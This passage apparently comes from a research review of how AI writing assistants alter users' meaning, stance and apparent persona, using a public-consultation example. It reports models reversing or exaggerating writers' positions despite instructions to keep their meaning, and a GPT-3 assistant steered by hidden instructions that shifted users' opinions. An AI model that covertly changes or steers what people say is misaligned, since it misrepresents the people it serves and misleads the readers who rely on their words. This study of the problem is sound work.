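Assisted comments could all differ from one another and still misrepresent their authors, so researchers have to compare each text with what its author meant. Small changes in wording can matter. If an assistant changes the vendor's "100 metre away nobody comes" to "fewer customers come", her comment still opposes the ban, but it now suggests that her business could survive the move.

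### Neutral essays about money

In a study published in March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o-mini to use however they liked. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

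Among people who relied heavily on the model, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than in the group without AI. For example, if 40% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided how much to use it. Afterwards, the researchers classed 28 of the 55 as light users, who said the model had written less than 40% of their text and whose chat logs were consistent with that. They classed the other 27 as heavy users. Twelve of the 55 had refused to let the model write any of the essay. People with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, and so more likely to be heavy users.

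Suppose the model changes nobody's stance and 40% of people write a neutral essay with or without it. Then 18 of the 45 people without AI access and 22 of the 55 with access would write one. If 18 of those 22 happen to be among 27 heavy users, two thirds of the heavy users' essays would be neutral, compared with 40% in the group without AI. The model would seem to have raised the share by 67% even though it had no effect. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem. So would asking people for their opinion first, but the questionnaire before the essay covered only their writing habits and their views on AI.

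In two of the published chat logs, users arrived at neutral essays in different ways. One heavy user told the model to argue that people need money for their basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. That essay was balanced because the user wanted it to be. Another user asked for an objective paragraph, then a subjective one and then a conclusion, without ever giving an opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the model's essays fail to convey what users think, which may be true of the second essay but not of the first.

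The heavy users' essays also contained about half as many pronouns as those written without AI, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone were with theirs. A similar change would hurt the vendor, because her best evidence is what she sees at the station every morning.

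### Essays from before ChatGPT

A second experiment avoids self-selection because no participant chose how to use the AI. It uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021. An expert commented on each first draft, and the student then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

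To measure changes in meaning, the researchers used a program to convert every draft and revision into a list of numbers, as in the similarity scores described earlier. They then used principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the texts differed most, and plotted each text as a point along those two axes. An arrow from each draft to its revision shows how far the text moved and in which direction. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. Those for the models' revisions were mostly long and nearly parallel, and many ended in a region that contained no student essays.

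Parallel arrows are good evidence of a pull towards a common point, but the map doesn't show what that point stands for. It could be support for self-driving cars, more formal prose or both. The models certainly changed the style, cutting pronouns by 40% to 60% and using 57% to 90% more adjectives when asked for a general revision. Abdulhai and colleagues believe the models also pushed the essays towards supporting self-driving cars, but the researchers base this on examples and did not count how many essays changed sides.

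Their best-known finding is that models changed the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar. However, the models were also given the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. Comments on the argument conflict with an instruction to fix only the grammar. The shifts are much smaller in the appendix's version of the test, which leaves out the comments.

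| Instruction | Expert's comments included? | Shift, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Shift, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise for grammar | no | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | no | 0.347 | 0.240 |
| Rewrite at a similar length | yes | 0.312 | 0.294 |
| Expand the ideas | yes | 0.354 | 0.383 |

Without the comments, grammar correction moved the essays about a ninth as far as rewriting did with Gemini and a fifth as far with GPT-5-mini. When the researchers drew the map with a different program, adding the comments roughly tripled the shift from grammar correction. The paper calls the second instruction in the table "minimal" editing, but the researchers prompted the models to rewrite the essay. A participant who asks only for corrections therefore runs a much smaller risk than the paper's summary suggests.

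Grammar correction by AI can change a writer's meaning or stance. One student wrote that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". GPT-5-mini changed this to say they were "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and added a recommendation for further testing. Another student argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku reversed the reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The researchers picked these examples, so we don't know how common such errors are.

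A large change isn't always bad, as another of the essays shows. The student described a car accident, weighed both sides and ended by saying they were wary of self-driving cars and wouldn't buy one. In their own revision, they clearly opposed popularising the cars and added a new reason, the loss of driving jobs. GPT-5-mini's general revision kept the wariness and the refusal to buy, but it also supported "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. Both revisions added a position on public policy, but only the first came from the student. The length of an arrow doesn't show whether an added position is the writer's own. This is a serious limitation for less fluent participants, because a faithful version of the vendor's comment would have to be very different from her 24 words.

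People may be more careful when something depends on the text, so Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at peer reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. They selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review by a person and one that a detection program attributed to a language model. The reviews attributed to a model gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. They were less than half as likely to criticise a paper's clarity and more than twice as likely to praise its reproducibility. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so differences between papers can't explain this. However, reviewers who hand a review to a model may also have read the paper less closely, which might explain it. If the pattern carries over to consultations, the council could receive a roughly accurate count of objections but an inaccurate account of people's reasons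 for objecting.

### Close to the original, but in the wrong direction

Sourati and colleagues concluded from their rewriting experiment that the core content survived. This does not necessarily contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Sourati and colleagues measured how close each text stayed to its own original, while the parallel arrows from Abdulhai and colleagues show which way the texts moved. Each text can stay close to its original even as all of them shift in the same direction.

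Most rewrites in the experiment by Sourati and colleagues had a similarity above 0.95, but even 0.95 allows more change than it seems to. If each text is a point at a distance of 1 from the centre, two texts with a similarity of 0.95 are √(2 × 0.05), or about 0.32, apart. That distance isn't negligible, though one can't compare it directly with the shifts in the table because the two teams used different programs. They also used different kinds of text, and stories and scientific abstracts give a model less opportunity to alter a political position than essays for or against something do.

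A text can keep its overall message and still commit its author to something new. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, altered one claim in each of 80 passages, for example by changing "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent" or "some streams" to "all streams". Four language models assessed whether each altered passage kept the original's meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrongly approved 12 of 73 passages when the rest of the text was unchanged, and 60 of 77 when another model had reworded everything around the altered sentence. For the other three models, the rate of wrong approvals rose by 23 to 35 percentage points. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but described it as minor and approved the passage.

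The experiment shows that a second model may fail to catch these errors. It doesn't show how often writing assistants make them, because Kaliutau inserted them deliberately. If an assistant rewrote the vendor's whole comment and changed "nobody comes" to "fewer customers come", a model that compared the two versions might well approve the change. More specific instructions help. With a short checklist covering certainty, frequency and scope, DeepSeek approved only one of 78 altered passages.

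### Nine models told to keep the meaning

Researchers can more easily test whether edits favour one side of a political question, because they can give a model texts from both sides. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues did this with nine models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026). They used old Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They asked the models to improve each post, polish it or make it more engaging, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. In a second task, the models drafted posts from one-sentence arguments on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty.

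A set of five programs scored the stance of each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with typical human-written texts on each side. The bias of an edit is the difference between the two scores:

β = *y* − *x*

Here *x* is the score of the original and *y* the score of the edited version, so a positive β means the edit moved the text towards "in favour".

In a balanced sample, the average bias distinguishes a pull to one side from a general strengthening of opinions. Suppose edits move supporters' scores from 0.7 to 0.9 and opponents' scores from 0.3 to 0.1. Both groups become more extreme, as assisted writers seemed to in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but the shifts cancel out and the average bias is zero. If the opponents' scores move only to 0.25, the average bias is 0.075 in favour.

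Edits by Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. The posts became more favourable to legal abortion, feminism, concern about climate change, Clinton and Trump. A left-wing bias alone would not explain the shift towards Trump, so part of the overall shift may come from the model making posts sound more positive. The other models showed similar patterns, though some of their biases could be due to chance.

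These averages leave out edits that pushed a text past the midpoint, because Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that people wouldn't publish the opposite of their own view. They report these reversals separately. The table gives the share of texts starting on each side that switched to the other, for Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model.

| Topic | Gemma: for → against | Gemma: against → for | Luna: for → against | Luna: against → for |
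|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control (drafted posts) | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty (drafted posts) | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Luna reversed the stance of far fewer Twitter posts than Gemma did, so the risk today is probably lower than it was in tests of older models. But about one in five of the posts Luna drafted from arguments against gun control still supported gun control.

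Some of the reversals are real. One sarcastic post made fun of alarm about cracking ice and called climate change a hoax in its hashtag. The model Ministral 3 8B rewrote it as a sincere warning about the climate. Other reversals may be scoring errors. The programs classified only 82% of human-written posts about feminism correctly, and they might count a rewrite as supportive just because it is cheerful. No people rated the edited posts. One of the three requests, to make a post "more engaging", could also lead a model to change more than the wording.

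A participant would probably notice if her comment against the ban now supported it. She is less likely to notice a small shift, especially in a language she doesn't read well.

### Does a model's own opinion predict its edits?

Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked the models to write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored these statements in the same way. The models' stated opinions correlated with the bias of their edits at 0.41, which means they account for about 17% of the variation in bias. The researchers suggest that a model's opinions influence its edits, but both could also have a common cause, such as a tendency in the training data to write about certain topics in a positive tone.

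Atheism is the clearest exception, because the models' statements favoured it but their edits tended to move posts against it. Perhaps the models soften attacks on religion, which makes the posts resemble religious ones. Gemma, for example, turned a post claiming that Jesus "wasn't real" into one about how his story continues to inspire people. To find out whether an assistant treats both sides fairly, a council would therefore have to give it comments for and against the ban and compare each one before and after editing, rather than ask for its opinion on food carts.

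The result may also depend on instructions that participants never see. When the researchers told Gemma that it supported conservative views, its edits shifted texts less towards support for legal abortion, and with stronger wording they shifted texts the other way. On X (formerly Twitter), the "Explain this post" feature uses the model Grok to add context to posts, though it doesn't edit them. Its explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced most of this difference to a single guideline in X's instructions, which encouraged the model to challenge "mainstream narratives". The vendor would have reason to worry about such instructions if the council that proposed the ban also ran the writing assistant.

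### When people read one another's edited posts

On a social network, a biased edit can affect more than one text, because other people read it and may change their minds. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe this with a mathematical model that repeats three steps:

1. Everyone writes a post that expresses their current opinion, and the AI edits it. A post with score *x* becomes *mx* + (1 − *m*)*v*, the same formula as in the first section, where *v* is the AI's default and *m* is the share of the writer's position that remains.
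2. Everyone reads the edited posts of the people they follow and takes an average, giving more weight to those who influence them more.
3. Everyone updates their opinion by combining their original opinion with this average:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the edited posts they read

The number λ measures a person's stubbornness from 0 to 1. At 1, people would never change their minds, and at 0 they would forget their original opinion entirely.

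If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on the others, the average opinion doesn't depend on who follows whom, so it is simple to calculate. Suppose stubbornness is 0.3, *m* is 0.9, the default *v* is 0.8 and the average opinion starts at 0.5. The first edit moves the average post to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. After people read these posts, their average opinion is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. Their next posts start from 0.521, and the AI moves those towards 0.8 as well.

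| Round | Average opinion | Average edited post |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.534 | 0.561 |
| 3 | 0.543 | 0.568 |
| Eventually | 0.557 | 0.581 |

The process settles when another round no longer changes the average opinion *a*:

*a* = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9*a* + 0.08) = 0.206 + 0.63*a*

This gives *a* = 0.206/0.37, or about 0.557. A single edit shifted the average post by 0.03, but repeated exchange shifted the average opinion by 0.057, almost twice as much. The average opinion stays below 0.8 because people keep giving some weight to their original opinions.

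In general, the final shift in opinion equals the shift from a single edit multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 − *m*(1 − λ)). This factor is greater than 1 only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. When *m* is 0.9, that requires stubbornness (λ) to be below about 0.47. If stubbornness were 0.6, the average opinion would settle at 0.519, and repeated exchange would shift opinions less than the first edit shifted the posts.

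Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter accounts, using the biases they had measured for Gemma. When 60% of users had Gemma edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single edit. That was the largest shift across a range of assumptions about how stubborn people are and what they think at the start. The opinions were simulated, and nobody has measured this amplification among actual users. The simulation also assumes that people take edited posts at face value. Readers who recognise AI writing and discount it would be less affected.

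Amplification requires participants to read one another's comments, which they usually don't do in a one-off consultation. The vendor sends her comment to the council and never sees the lawyer's. In the example, the process would stop after the first edit, with the average comment at 0.53 and the average opinion still at 0.5. The council would slightly overestimate support for its proposal, but the edited comments wouldn't change other participants' minds. An online forum where residents reply to one another for several weeks is closer to the model. There, the AI's bias could influence even people who never use the AI, who would then pass the bias on in their own comments.

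## How do readers see assisted writers, and do the writers accept the result?

Officials who read a comment also form an impression of its writer. An assistant could keep every fact the vendor gave and still make her seem calmer, surer or better educated than she is. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call a systematic change of this kind a persona distortion in *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance*. The paper is another version of their study of British writers, which measured how readers saw the assisted texts and whether the writers accepted them.

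Each of the 1,501 writers received three political propositions from a balanced pool of 100, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory for everyone eligible. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then wrote a second paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. Writers had to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then choose which of the two paragraphs they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

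Another 10,017 people, who didn't know about the AI, read ten paragraphs each and rated the text and its writer on 29 attributes. For each attribute, the distortion is a simple difference:

distortion = average rating of the assisted texts − average rating of the same writers' own texts

The main analysis left out the 15.7% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have sent the AI version.

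### Clearer, surer and apparently richer

In the version of the paper that earlier sections cited, assisted paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and their writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their political opinions. The other version puts these figures at 9.0, 22.7 and 4.3. It also gives results for other attributes, all on scales from 0 to 100:

| Attribute | Change with AI |
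|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +8.9 |
| Relevant | +8.3 |
| Confident | +7.4 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Excited | +4.1 |
| Fearful | −0.6 |
| Open to changing their mind | −0.7 |
| Disgusted | −3.1 |
| Angry | −3.2 |

All 29 attributes changed by a statistically significant amount, but with 2.9 million ratings even a trivial change can be significant. The 0.6-point drop in fear is too small for anyone to notice, but the gain in informativeness is large enough to affect which comments an official takes seriously.

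Readers also guessed each writer's background. The odds that they took a writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high when the writer used AI. For example, if they had guessed "native speaker" for 80% of the unassisted texts, they would have guessed it for about 94% of the assisted ones. The odds that they guessed a higher level of education were 5.3 times as high, and the odds that they guessed a higher income were 4.4 times as high. The odds that they guessed the writer was white were only 1.1 times as high.

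This could protect the vendor from readers who take people less seriously when their English is poor. It could also mislead a council that wants to know whether immigrants have answered its consultation. Sourati and colleagues similarly found that AI rewriting amplified stylistic features linked to dominant groups and suppressed others.

A change counted as "distortion" is not necessarily an error, because the comparison is with the writer's own text, which may itself give a false impression. The vendor is certain that she will lose her customers. If her broken sentences make her seem unsure, an assistant that makes her sound certain corrects the impression, but the formula still counts the change as distortion. Röttger and colleagues therefore also compared readers' impressions with what writers had reported about themselves, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made the impressions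 less accurate, which is strong evidence against the idea that the models merely revealed what people had struggled to express. But this result is an average over a sample that matched the British population in age, gender and race, so impressions of the least fluent writers could still have become more accurate.

### Why hesitant writers changed most

AI help raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers at the 10th percentile but by only 2.6 points for those at the 90th, probably because models write in a confident tone for everyone.

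Some of the contrast of 15.7 points must come from regression to the mean. About ten people read each paragraph, so most of the luck in their ratings averages out. A rough calculation shows how much could remain if AI raised everyone's confidence equally:

contrast due to luck = 2.56 × (*d*²/10) / √(*b*² + *d*²/10)

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the real differences between paragraphs, *d* is the standard deviation of readers' ratings of the same paragraph, and 2.56 is the number of standard deviations between the 10th and 90th percentiles of a bell curve. For people's own paragraphs, the published standard deviation of apparent confidence is 24.1. If that figure describes single ratings, then *b*² + *d*² = 24.1², and the result depends on how closely readers agreed.

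| Share of variation due to the paragraphs | Contrast due to luck | Share of the observed contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4.9 points | 31% |
| 25% | 8.1 points | 52% |
| 10% | 12.7 points | 81% |

The first row uses the level of agreement among Noy and Zhang's graders, who judged work from their own occupations. Ordinary readers guessing a stranger's confidence may well agree less. If so, luck could explain half of the contrast, but nearly all of it only if readers hardly agreed at all.

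Separate evidence also indicates that the convergence is real. With AI, the standard deviation of writers' apparent confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Chance differences in how harsh or generous readers are wouldn't alone cause this drop, because they affect assisted paragraphs too. The scale's upper limit may have contributed, since a writer already rated 95 can gain only five points. Still, ratings became significantly more alike for 22 of the 29 attributes.

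So the same change both equalizes and homogenizes. Suppose the vendor and a retired teacher both write comments that sound hesitant. The vendor has no doubts but lacks the words, while the teacher can't decide whether the food carts block the pavement. If an assistant makes both sound sure, it helps the vendor but misrepresents the teacher. Both now sound closer to the lawyer in confidence, and the council can no longer tell that the teacher was undecided.

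### Stronger opinions in one study, neutral essays in another

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who relied heavily on GPT-4o-mini wrote more neutral essays. Differences in the models' input may help explain the contrast.

In the experiment with essays about money, users didn't have to tell the model their opinion, and even a leading question could produce a balanced answer. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the answer described the relationship as "complex and multifaceted" and listed points on several sides. The participant took what was useful and still wrote an essay largely in favour of money, but someone who had pasted in the answer would have submitted a neutral essay.

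The British writers, by contrast, had already taken a position, and the model received a rating, reasons or a complete paragraph. Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026), in *Stance Drift*, tested what models do with a fixed position. They gave nine models 112 debate topics and one of five positions on each, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A second copy of the same model then read the argument and identified the position. With GPT-5.4, it recovered the original position this often:

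| Position given to the model | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6% |
| Agree | 14.7% |
| Neutral | 70.3% |
| Disagree | 13.6% |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2% |

Moderate positions mostly became strong ones on the same side, while strong positions rarely softened. An argument that gives only reasons in favour, without doubts or exceptions, probably reads as strong agreement. However, a model read the arguments and may have overestimated their strength. Liu and colleagues also had people read the arguments on one proposition, and this small comparison suggested that the shift came partly from the writing and partly from the model's reading of it.

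Tsirtsis and colleagues give an example of how hedges disappear in editing. Llama 3.1 8B changed the opening of a Twitter user's feminist post from "I guess" to "I'm proud". The post's score rose from 0.704 to 0.965 on their scale, where 1 means fully in favour.

A model may therefore have several defaults. It may write a balanced text when it has no position to argue, and a firm one for each side when it has. These defaults can make writers within each camp more alike while making the two camps look further apart. Suppose the defaults are 90 for supporters and 10 for opponents, and each final text is 80% the writer's own position and 20% the default. A mild supporter at 60 moves to 66, a strong supporter at 95 moves to 94, and a mild opponent at 40 moves to 34. The gap between the two supporters shrinks from 35 points to 28, but the gap between the mild supporter and the mild opponent grows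 from 20 points to 32.

The results by type of input fit this explanation. AI made people seem most extreme when the model had only their list of reasons. A later study that used only such lists found a distortion of 7.4 points, compared with an average of 4.5 across all inputs in the main study. A list of reasons shows which side someone is on but often not how strongly they feel, so the model has to supply the strength itself.

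| Study | What the model received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues | An open question, often with no opinion | More neutral essays among heavy users |
| Liu and colleagues | One of five positions | Moderate positions became strong |
| Röttger and colleagues | A rating, reasons or a full paragraph | Writers seemed somewhat more extreme |

The explanation is untested because no study gave the same people both kinds of task. The experiments also used different topics and models, and the heavy users in the essay experiment had chosen to rely on AI. Good writing might also have created part of the apparent extremity. Readers who found a writer confident tended to see a more extreme opinion (correlation 0.60), as did readers who found a paragraph clear (0.52).

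The two patterns would cause different mistakes in the food-cart consultation. If residents ask an assistant what to think about the ban, the council will overestimate how many people are undecided. If they give it their own reasons, the council may count supporters and opponents correctly but overestimate how much they disagree, and overlook a compromise that most of them would accept.

### Approved with few edits

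Writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63.0% of cases, even though it could misrepresent them. They preferred their own in 15.7% and had no preference in about a fifth. They had already written a paragraph themselves, so choosing the AI's saved them no work. In 52.1% of the cases where they preferred the AI version, or about a third of all cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

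Writers also edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, although the instructions told them to edit until the text reflected their opinion. Most edits were small, with a median similarity of 0.96 between the original and edited versions, where 1 means identical. Nothing depended on these paragraphs, so people might take more care over a comment that could save their business. But the writers were in Britain, where most people speak English from childhood. A participant with weaker English would find it harder to notice and fix a shift in tone.

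The same writers also rated, from 0 to 100, how acceptable they would find various changes. Being made to seem clearer scored 80.8, more informative 72.5 and more relevant 71.7. Being made to seem more politically extreme scored 35.0, and 68.8% of writers objected to it, while 44.8% objected to being made to seem more moderate. Writers also generally disliked the idea of AI changing how others saw their emotions or demographic background.

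Röttger and colleagues see a tension between these objections and the choices people made, but it may be smaller than it looks. People chose between two whole paragraphs, and someone could reasonably accept a slightly stronger opinion in exchange for a much more informative text. The 4.5-point difference is also an average, so some writers who objected to seeming more extreme may have received a paragraph that didn't make them seem so. The low rate of editing is harder to reconcile with the objections, because editing would have let people keep the clarity and restore their own opinion.

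Writers may be unable to see the problem because they read the paragraph knowing what they meant, while a stranger has only the words. The vendor could approve "I strongly oppose this proposal" because she does oppose it, without realising that readers will imagine someone who refuses to negotiate.

Research suggests that writers' sense of authorship depends on how they work with the AI. In *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a writing assistant for online mental health support, several participants who had edited the system's text described themselves as proofreaders, not authors. Participants felt more ownership when the intent came from them and they could accept or reject individual suggestions. Röttger and colleagues cite *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 19 people about co-writing with AI, to support the view that writers keep a sense of control.

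However, a sense of ownership is a poor guide to how much the model contributed. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people used about 28% to 30% of the AI's text in their drafts and made fewer edits than when they wrote alone. When the assistant imitated their style, they used about five percentage points more of its text and felt the result was more their own. An assistant that imitated the vendor's style could therefore make her less likely to notice that it had changed her reasons.

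### Warnings, instructions and a better selection

If people approve distorted texts because they don't know about the distortion, a warning should help. In November and December 2025, Röttger and colleagues repeated the writing task with 669 new people. Some saw a pop-up before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Depending on their group, they read a warning that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, a message that AI makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both.

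In the control group, writers edited 23.1% of paragraphs and preferred the AI version in 57.8% of cases. None of the pop-ups changed either rate significantly. With roughly 460 to 560 paragraphs per group, the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

Röttger and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why writers prefer AI text. The pop-up described what AI tends to do but didn't show what it had done to the paragraph on the screen, so a writer could believe the warning and still not know which sentence to change. A message that pointed out a missing "perhaps" might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

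They tested two changes to the AI in a third study, with 769 writers, between December 2025 and January 2026. The first was a 113-word instruction telling the model that AI makes people seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this and that it should preserve their stance. Any reduction in how extreme writers seemed was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reports that models in research by Tsirtsis and colleagues also shifted the position of posts even when told not to.

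The second change, called reranking, made the model write several paragraphs and used predictions of readers' reactions to pick one:

1. A program trained on the ratings from the main study read the writer's list of reasons and predicted where readers would place that person's own paragraph on the scale from 0 to 100.
2. The assistant wrote ten candidate paragraphs from the same list.
3. A second program predicted where readers would place each candidate.
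4. The system picked the candidate with the lowest penalty.

The penalty depends on how much further the candidate is from the middle of the scale than the writer's own text:

δ = |predicted score of candidate − 50| − |predicted score of own text − 50|

If δ is positive, the candidate seems more extreme than the writer, and the penalty is 0.688 × δ. If δ is zero or negative, the candidate seems equally or more moderate, and the penalty is 0.448 × |δ|. Each weight is the share of writers who had objected to that kind of change.

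Suppose the programs predict that readers would place a mild opponent's own text at 30, which is 20 points from the middle. A candidate at 22 is 8 points more extreme and gets a penalty of 5.5. A candidate at 41 is 11 points more moderate and gets a penalty of 4.9. The system picks the second, although it is further from the writer's position, because the penalty is heavier for exaggeration, which people mind more than softening.

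The formula ignores which side a text is on. A candidate at 70 is also 20 points from the middle, so it would have no penalty even though it supports the proposal that the writer opposes. The method relies on the list of reasons to keep the assistant on the writer's side.

Reranking cut the distortion in stance by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the resulting paragraphs to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking. Reranking also reduced the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17%.

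The researchers attribute this to the way readers form impressions. Reranking reduced the change in an attribute more when that attribute was more closely correlated with extremity. If a confident tone makes an opinion seem stronger, an assistant can't easily make a writer sound confident without also making their opinion seem stronger.

How much this trade-off matters depends on who runs the assistant. A company that trains models to please users has little reason to accept a drop of ten percentage points in preference. A council running a consultation doesn't compete for users in the same way, and nearly half of the writers still preferred the reranked text. It might accept less polished text in return for a more accurate picture of what residents think.

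The trade-off may also be weaker with models that check their own work. Liu and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to compare its draft with the assigned position and revise it if necessary. The model that read the text did a similar check. These checks, combined with a medium level of reasoning, raised the share of positions recovered from 59.3% to 77.5%. Exaggeration remained the most common error, and about 30% of moderate positions still came out as strong (calculated from the study's figures). The study didn't ask anyone whether they liked the revised texts.

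### More trust, as long as nobody mentions the AI

Two more studies tested whether distortion affects what readers do. In the first, 802 people played a trust game. Each saw a paragraph, received 20 pence and decided how much of the money to give to the author. They believed that the author would receive three times what they gave and could return any part of it, so giving money made sense only if they trusted the author. In reality, there was no live author, and everyone got back one and a half times what they had given.

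In the second study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph on each. As a control, everyone also read an irrelevant text about something like coral reefs or lighthouses.

Both studies used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the main experiment, each with one unassisted and one assisted text by the same person. AI had changed readers' impressions a lot in half of the pairs and only a little in the rest. Readers trusted assisted writers substantially more, and AI texts persuaded them more when the AI had distorted impressions more.

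This doesn't mean that people find misrepresentation persuasive. The researchers sorted the pairs by the average size of the change across 20 attributes, and the largest changes in the main study were improvements in qualities such as informativeness. In a "high-distortion" pair, a thin paragraph may therefore have become a detailed one, and the added detail could persuade people even if the new text represented the writer perfectly. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have to compare equally informative texts that differed in how well they matched their writers' opinions.

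The vendor seems to need this kind of trust, but an official might not give it to her. The participants had to read each paragraph and decide on it, while an official may skim hundreds. On Change.org, petitions also scored higher for persuasiveness after the site introduced its AI tool, but they attracted no more signatures.

The readers in all these studies also had no reason to think about AI. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), a study of 261 people, readers saw a text's supposed author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after learning that AI had written it. The drop was greatest for emotional and personal writing, and people who knew more about AI were more tolerant. The penalty might be smaller in a consultation, because a comment on food carts is less personal than a letter of condolence, and correcting someone's grammar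 isn't the same as writing the text for them.

If the council asks participants to tick a box when they have used AI, the benefit may depend on who answers honestly. If the vendor ticks it because an assistant turned her notes into sentences, an official might doubt that she observed the ten minutes between bus and train herself. A consultant who used the same assistant but left the box empty would keep the official's trust.

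## Does writing with an AI assistant change the writer's own opinion?

The retired teacher who can't decide about the food carts might write his comment with an assistant and find that it supports the ban. He may still be undecided, in which case he could notice the mistake when he rereads the comment. Or the assistant may have persuaded him, so that he now agrees with every word. Many of the British writers studied by Röttger and colleagues said the AI's paragraph reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. Some may have meant that the model had expressed their view well, and others that they liked the view they had just read.

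To find out, researchers survey people after they write and compare those who used the assistant with those who wrote alone, because writing about a topic can change someone's mind even without AI. Abdulhai and colleagues compared only the essays, so their result can't show whether heavy users of GPT-4o-mini had also become more neutral about money.

Surveys have weaknesses too. Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find, so researchers often mix in unrelated questions. Participants who have just argued for a position may also not want to contradict themselves five minutes later. This problem is harder to deal with because their answers look the same as those of people who have changed their minds.

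### An assistant with a view on social media

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the first large experiment on this question, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a post in a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation whenever they paused. In one group, hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad. Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence.

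Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely without its help, and about one in four accepted no suggestions at all. Even so, compared with having no assistant, the favourable assistant about doubled the odds that a sentence praised social media, and the critical one doubled the odds of criticism. On average, the posts moved about half a standard deviation towards the assistant's side. Posts written quickly moved most, but those that took four to six minutes still moved by 0.34 standard deviations, so haste can't explain the whole effect.

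In the survey, 35% of people who had written alone said that social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, less than half as much as the texts did. Part of this difference may come from the survey question, which measured opinions crudely because it offered only a few answers. But the difference also suggests that people let the assistant write some things that they didn't come to believe.

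Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because people who have stated an opinion may feel committed to it. These recollections also differed between the groups, by 0.14 standard deviations, although random assignment should have made their earlier opinions about equal. Some participants may have forgotten that their opinion had changed.

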